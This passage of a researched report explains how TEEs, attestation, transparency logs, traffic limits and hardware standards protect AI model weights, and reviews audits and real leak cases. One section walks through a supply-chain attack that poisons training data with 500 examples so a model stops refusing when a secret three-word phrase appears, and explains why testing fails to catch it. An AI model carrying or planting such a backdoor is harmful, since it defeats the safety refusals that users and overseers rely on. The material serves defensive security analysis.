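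4. A genuine chip reports m′, and the key server releases K.

If a second team compiles the same source on its own machine, it gets m and notices the difference. The developer can therefore require both teams to report the same value before adding that value to the approved list, so the engineer would have to corrupt both machines. This check does not help if the reviewers missed a malicious line in the source, or if both teams download the same poisoned library or compiler.

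A public log makes approvals visible to people outside the build team. It is a list that anyone can read and to which its operator can only add. The log combines its entries in a tree of hashes. For four measurements a, b, c and d, the top of the tree is

R = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d))

To show that b is in the log, the operator supplies a and H(c ‖ d), and the client recomputes R. Each proof needs only about 20 hashes for a log with a million entries. If the operator later removes b, R changes, and anyone who kept the old value can detect the change.

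A key server can refuse any measurement that is not in the log. The engineer in the example would then have to publish m′, and an auditor who tried to reproduce it would fail. But the auditor has to check m′ before the key server releases K, because nobody can take K back. A log therefore works best with a waiting period, like the one RAND recommends for code changes. A developer that keeps its source secret can still publish the measurements and let a trusted auditor rebuild the images in private.

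Smaller programs are easier to audit, and a valid report leaves less unproved when the program is simple. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes a protected service that passes requests and responses between users and AI providers unchanged. If the service rewrote them, a valid report would show that the rewriting code had run, but not that the provider received what the user wrote.

### Are the weights benign?

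Attestation can show that a server loaded a weights file with a given hash, but not that the developer trained the model on clean data or that the model has no backdoor.

Even showing h takes an extra step, because the server usually decrypts the weights after the chip has measured the image. On TDX, the loading program can hash the weights and add h to a register that accepts new measurements while the machine runs. *Proof of Cloud* notes that SEV-SNP has no comparable registers. On SEV-SNP, the developer could instead write the expected value of h into the image and have the program reject any file whose hash doesn't match. In both cases, the verifier relies on the loading program to compute the hash correctly.

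Suppose a developer uses an outside library to prepare a model's training data. An employee of the library's supplier adds code that inserts 500 examples into the data. After training on them, the model no longer refuses requests that contain a certain three-word phrase.

| Step | What the check shows | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| The developer downloads the library | The supplier's signature is valid | The supplier signed the malicious code |
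| Two teams build the training image | Their measurements match | Both images contain the library |
| The developer trains the model inside a TEE | The approved image ran | The model learned the backdoor |
| Testers try harmful requests | The model refuses them | No request contained the phrase |
| The developer signs h | Later changes to the weights will be detectable | The backdoor is already in the weights |
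| A server loads the model | The file has the hash h | Users get the backdoored model |

Further random testing would probably not help. If the employee chose a three-word phrase from a list of 10,000 words, there are a trillion possibilities. Testers who try a million of them have a one-in-a-million chance of finding the right one.

The developer could keep a signed record that links h to the hashes of the training program and the data. If someone later discovers what the library did, the record shows which models it affected. The developer has to hash the data both before and after the library processes it, because the original files in this example are clean. Even a complete record shows only where the weights came from, so people still have to examine the data, the code and the model's behaviour.

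### Is the machine still trustworthy?

The minimum-version condition suggested earlier for SEV-SNP also works on TDX, whose reports include security version numbers. Chip makers raise a component's number when they fix a serious flaw in it. The key server can then require

vᵢ ≥ minᵢ for every component i

where vᵢ is the reported version and minᵢ is the lowest version the developer accepts. If the minimums for two components are 5 and 6, a machine that reports 4 and 7 fails, because the newer second component does not make up for the old first one. An update that does not affect security can leave the numbers unchanged, so the developer does not have to edit the policy each time.

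Raising a minimum can reduce a developer's server capacity. If 300 of its 1,000 servers have not yet installed a fix, the new minimum blocks those 300 from getting K the next time they start. The developer has to choose between losing up to 30 per cent of its capacity and running the model on machines with a known flaw.

Version numbers apply to every chip with the same firmware. To exclude a single chip, the maker revokes its certificate, and verifiers check a list of revoked certificates. *TEE Anchor* points out that someone first has to report the compromised machine to the maker, and the maker may take time to act. An organisation that issues its own certificates can revoke one immediately. The developer also has to decide what the key server does when it cannot download the latest list. If it continues with an old list, an attacker who blocks the download can keep using a revoked chip.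 If it stops, a network fault can take the model offline.

Revocation works only after someone discovers the problem. A thief who copies an attestation key has no reason to announce it, and the original chip goes on working normally. Once the developer finds out, it has to do more than reject the key:

- **Check past releases.** The key server's records show when it released K in response to reports signed with the stolen key. Some of those reports may have been forgeries, and their signatures look the same as genuine ones.
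- **Replace K.** If any release was doubtful, the developer has to encrypt the weights again, as after any other leak of K.
- **Give the chip a new signing key, or retire it.** On the main server TEEs, a security update changes the chip's signing key. That is enough if the thief copied only the old key. It is not enough if they have the underlying secret, as in the 2021 voltage attack on AMD's processors, because they can derive the new key too.

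According to Unmitigated Risk, hardware roots of trust have "a demonstrated shelf life". Developers should therefore plan to replace them, as they do with other equipment.

Repeating attestation while the model runs can reveal a change to the machine if it affects a runtime register or a version number. An intruder who exploits a bug in the approved program may not affect either. A failed check also comes too late to protect K, although the developer can still stop sending users' data to that machine.

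### What if the signature scheme fails?

Attestation is also secure only if no one can calculate a chip's private key from the public key in its certificate. Anyone who could do this could forge reports without touching a server. Revoking individual chips would not help, because every chip that used the same signature scheme would have the same weakness.

A large enough quantum computer could calculate the private keys for ECDSA, the signature scheme that Intel's attestation uses. Chip makers will therefore have to move attestation to quantum-resistant signatures before anyone builds such a computer.

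## How do AI developers use these protections, and what has been tested in practice?

Large technology companies already run AI services inside TEEs to hide users' data, including from their own staff, but using the same hardware to guard model weights is still mostly a plan. Auditors have examined two of the services, and the most serious mistakes they reported were in how one company had set up its software around the chip.

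| System | Status | What it sets out to protect | Insiders it addresses | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | In use since 2024, and on Google's cloud since mid-2026 | Users' data | Anyone with administrator access to a running server | Apple publishes the software and pays researchers who find flaws |
| Google's Private AI Compute | In use | Users' data | A rogue administrator at Google | An audit of 100 person-days |
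| Meta's Private Processing | In use | WhatsApp messages | Meta's own employees | Two audits with 49 findings |
| Anthropic's confidential inference | Research | Weights and users' data | An engineer acting alone | Published design only |
| OpenAI's 2024 proposal | Call for new hardware | Weights and users' data | Staff at data centres | Nothing to test yet |

### Services that hide users' data

Apple built Private Cloud Compute for requests too demanding for a phone or laptop, and at first ran it only on its own chips in its own data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the move to Google's cloud, where the service runs on Intel processors with TDX and NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. As well as using TDX to keep administrators out, Apple treats the host's firmware and operating system as part of the trusted computing base and gives nobody privileged access to them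 while they run. This is a sensible response to the attacks described earlier, since even the interposer attacks on DDR5 memory needed control of the host's software.

Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of every Google server in the service. For parts that could leak users' data, it requires attestation from at least two roots of trust made by different companies, so a forged Intel report of the kind TEE.fail made possible should not be enough to pass. Apple introduced these protections gradually during a preview period in summer 2026. Its promises cover users' data, not model weights.

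Google's Private AI Compute uses AMD's SEV-SNP on the servers that handle a request, and Google's own AI chips (TPUs) to run the model. A phone encrypts each request with a public key, and Google's key store holds the matching private key. The key store decrypts the request only for a server with a token from Borg Prime, the system that assigns work to Google's machines. Borg Prime issues that token after checking the server's attestation. This process is similar to releasing keys for model weights, except that Google runs every part of it.

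*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports on a review by the security company NCC Group. The reviewers tested Google's system against the goal that an administrator should get no user data, even by abusing the hypervisors on any number of servers. They rated their main findings as low risk. One was a timing leak in the relay that hides users' network addresses, which might let an attacker work out who had sent a request. Google replied that the number of users makes this difficult, and that it was fixing other findings.

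The review did not cover the SEV-SNP platform itself, so it provides no evidence about attacks such as BreakFAST. Anderson and colleagues also note that Google, acting as a company, could still read users' data, for example by having Borg Prime issue a false token. They consider this unavoidable because whoever designs the chip that runs the model can always build in a way to copy the data the chip processes.

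### What the auditors found at Meta

Meta's system lets WhatsApp users ask an AI model to summarise their messages without showing the messages to Meta. It runs on SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), Cloudflare keeps a log of the approved software images, and Fastly passes on requests so that Meta does not see where they come from.

NCC Group reported 21 weaknesses and the security company Trail of Bits reported 28, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) rates eight of the 28 weaknesses as high severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains four of the problems.

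| Flaw | What an attacker could have done | Meta's repair |
|---|---|---|
| The system loaded some settings after the chip had taken the measurement | A Meta insider could have made the approved image run malicious code without changing its measurement | Strict limits on what the settings may contain |
| The measurement left out the host's description of the server's hardware | A malicious hypervisor could have invented devices with access to the guest's memory | A new bootloader checks the description, and tampering now changes the measurement |
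| The user's app trusted the firmware version stated in the report | Someone who had compromised old firmware could have claimed that it was new | The app reads the version from AMD's signed certificate |
| The report contained no challenge | Someone who broke into one TEE once could have reused its report and keys on a fake server indefinitely | Each report includes a random number from the user's app |

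The last repair stopped the reuse of old reports, but not the relay attack on attested connections described earlier. Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of Trail of Bits' findings, partly fixed four, and chose to leave eight minor ones unfixed. It also restricted which processors the system trusts, as a precaution against physical attacks.

All four flaws would matter just as much in a system that guards weights. Using the first, an engineer could have made an approved loading program copy the weights to an outside address. The image would still have produced the measurement m, so the key server would have released K. The third shows that a key server that requires a minimum firmware version should check the version in the chip maker's certificate, not only the one in the report.

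Trail of Bits expects other TEE systems to contain similar mistakes. Meta would have found many of the flaws if it had tested what happens when a component misbehaves, which is much cheaper than designing a new chip.

### Does hiding the prompts also protect the weights?

Some companies now sell this kind of privacy to businesses. Cohere's *Security Model* says that its Model Vault Encrypted service should prevent the infrastructure provider, the model provider and Cohere from reading a customer's prompts. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that such services can also protect weights. If the developer decrypts the weights only inside the TEE, anyone trying to steal them has to break the same protections that hide the prompts.

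That argument holds only if no readable copy exists elsewhere. In a well-designed service, a user's prompt leaves the phone encrypted and only the TEE decrypts it. But a model's weights come out of a training cluster, and the developer may keep further copies for testing, research and backup. An insider can steal one of those copies without attacking the customer-facing servers. The audits of Google's and Meta's services tested whether user data could leak, so they provide little evidence about how well either company protects its weights.

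### Plans for guarding the weights

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a system meant to protect both. Most of the software that serves a model changes often, so Anthropic plans to keep it outside the trusted part. A small loader in a separate virtual machine would decrypt the data and pass it to the accelerator. The loader would accept only programs signed by a secure build server, which signs code after several engineers have reviewed it. This would prevent an engineer acting alone from running a malicious program next to the weights.

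For now, however, Anthropic would rely on its cloud providers to secure the buildings and the hypervisor, because the technology for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator is not well established. The first version would therefore restrict Anthropic's own engineers but trust the cloud administrator, even though that is the insider a TEE is best suited to stop. Anthropic describes the work as early and does not commit to a product. A possible extension would let outside organisations check the code and run their own key servers, so that Anthropic's staff could not approve a release alone.

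In a May 2024 blog post on secure infrastructure for AI, OpenAI called for each accelerator to have its own cryptographic identity, so that a developer could encrypt model weights for particular chips and keep them encrypted until they reached those chips. To guard against insiders at data centres, it proposed physical measures such as two-person rules.

NVIDIA's GPUs now have such identities, but ordinary key release still sends K to the CPU. In the later *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) also call for new security features in accelerators. The standard lists OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, and security staff from Anthropic among its contributors, with a disclaimer that this does not imply endorsement.

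### How a traffic limit slows an insider

Developers also use controls that do not depend on a chip's root of trust. When Anthropic introduced its "AI Safety Level 3" protections in May 2025, it said they included two-person authorisation for access to weights, a list of approved programs for staff computers, and early limits on traffic leaving systems that hold weights.

A traffic limit works because weights are much larger than anything those systems normally need to send out. Suppose a model has 500 billion parameters at two bytes each, which makes one terabyte. Over an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second, copying it takes

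8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours

so a thief could start after dinner and finish before midnight. If the developer limits all outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, the same copy takes

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

which gives the security team more than a week to notice. The limit still leaves plenty of room for the model's answers. At about four bytes per token, one megabyte per second carries 250,000 tokens per second.

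A TEE does not stop a researcher from stealing weights that their approved tools can read, but the traffic limit slows that researcher as much as anyone else. The limit does much less to protect smaller secrets such as documents, which the table assumes take up 100 kilobytes per page.

| What the thief sends out | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 1 megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|---|
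| The weights | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 11.6 days |
| The weights, compressed to four bits each | 250 gigabytes | 33 minutes | 2.9 days |
| 2,000 pages of documents | 200 megabytes | 1.6 seconds | 3.3 minutes |
| The key K | 32 bytes | Less than a microsecond | 32 microseconds |

The last row shows why it matters where a developer stores the encrypted weights. A thief who gets K can download them at full speed from ordinary cloud storage, but still has to wait 11.6 days if they are behind the same limit as the decrypted weights. The limit has to be in a device that the insider cannot reconfigure. It does nothing against someone who walks out with a drive, so developers also need two-person rules and guards.

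### What the SL5 standard requires of hardware

The *SL5 Standard* is a first draft, dated March 2026, of detailed rules for RAND's highest security level. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in 2025, wrote it with engineers from AI companies and data centres. The group wants developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, so the draft concentrates on things that take years to prepare, including new accelerators.

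Thiergart and colleagues say an accelerator should protect the model's weights even if an attacker controls the server around it. The table compares their requirements with what NVIDIA's GPUs offer.

| Requirement | What it should prevent | Where current GPUs stand |
|---|---|---|
| An identity key and attestation in the accelerator | A fake or altered accelerator | Available, but the check runs in a virtual machine on the CPU |
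| Memory isolation that the accelerator controls | A host that reads the weights or turns off their protection | Blackwell's isolation depends on a CPU TEE |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Someone who taps the connections | Available on Blackwell |
| Checks on every program that runs | A host that makes the accelerator leak the weights | Blackwell's checks depend on a CPU TEE, and do not cover harmful combinations of approved operations |
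| Tamper protection for the computing cores and memory | Physical attacks on plaintext | NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks |

Legitimate operations can be harmful in combination. Suppose one layer of a model multiplies its input by a table of weights with the rows (3, −1) and (2, 4). If the host sends the input (1, 0), the accelerator returns (3, 2), which is the first column of the table. If the host sends (0, 1), the accelerator returns the second column, (−1, 4). Loading these two inputs, multiplying them by the weights and returning the results has given the host a copy of the whole table.

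Thiergart and colleagues see two promising solutions. One is used in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator's firmware checks that operations run in an approved order, so the host cannot extract a result from partway through the model. Ascend-CC also removes the CPU from the trusted computing base. The other solution is to combine many operations into one large program and verify that it cannot leak weights. A developer could do this without the chip maker's help, but the software would be harder to write.

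The draft lists as open questions whether either method would work for training or for research into a model's inner workings, and whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. Chip makers cannot add the necessary features after they send a design to the factory.

Besides relying on the accelerator, the draft puts the weights in a "weight enclave", an isolated network inside one building where only tested and signed programs may run. Researchers cannot type commands directly into the enclave's machines. A hardware device limits outgoing traffic, but the draft does not yet specify the limit. Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights, and no staff member may be in the room alone.

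Under these rules, developers would have to carry weights between buildings on encrypted drives, which might rule out training one model across several sites. The authors also doubt that a private company's background checks are good enough against a foreign state, and think developers may need government help. They count a misaligned AI model as a kind of insider, but leave measures aimed specifically at such a model to a later version.

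### What thieves and leakers have taken

The best-documented insider theft at an AI company involved confidential documents rather than model weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than 2,000 pages between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. They described Google's TPU and GPU systems, its network cards, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Ding uploaded the pages from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account while preparing to start a company in China, then downloaded them to a personal computer shortly before resigning.

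In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant or knew that the theft would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood. He was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

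A TEE would not have helped, because Ding had access to the documents as an employee, and people have to be able to read documents. A traffic limit around the weights would not have helped either, because the documents were elsewhere on Google's network. Narrower access to the documents, or an alarm on uploads to personal accounts, would have been more useful. Google detected the theft, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, but could not undo it.

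In a 2026 RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that theft of algorithmic insights is hard to prevent because an insight, unlike a set of weights, generally cannot be isolated as a single digital file. It is spread across source code, documents, messages, experiments and people's memories. Their main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. Against the most capable states, this could mean isolated buildings and limits on remote work and travel, which would slow research.

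Weights have also leaked after developers shared them outside the company. In early 2023, Meta sent the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them online about a week later. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French company Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of Mistral's older models.

A TEE could have helped in Mistral's case by letting the company release the decryption key only to attested software that answered requests. The customer's employee would then have had no readable file to post. A determined customer could still have attached an interposer to its own server, but a casual leaker would probably not have bothered. Meta's researchers were meant to study the weights, so Meta would have had to give them a more restricted way to do so.

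In other incidents, people used a model without permission rather than copying it. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that people outside Anthropic gained access to its restricted Claude Mythos model with information from a breach at Mercor, which recruits people to give feedback on AI. Mercor's attackers had got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool. A TEE normally processes any request that its software accepts, so it would not have blocked these users.

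The same is true of distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers. This requires access only to the ordinary interface, not to the original weights. The Next Web reports that the White House has accused China of distillation on an industrial scale.

A late-2026 search of the web and news reports found no public case of a TEE preventing the theft of a model's weights, or of a thief obtaining weights by attacking a TEE. This is weak evidence either way, because developers' own documents describe few systems that use TEEs to guard weights, and companies have little reason to announce failed thefts. A successful theft might also go unnoticed, since a forged attestation report looks genuine in the key server's records.
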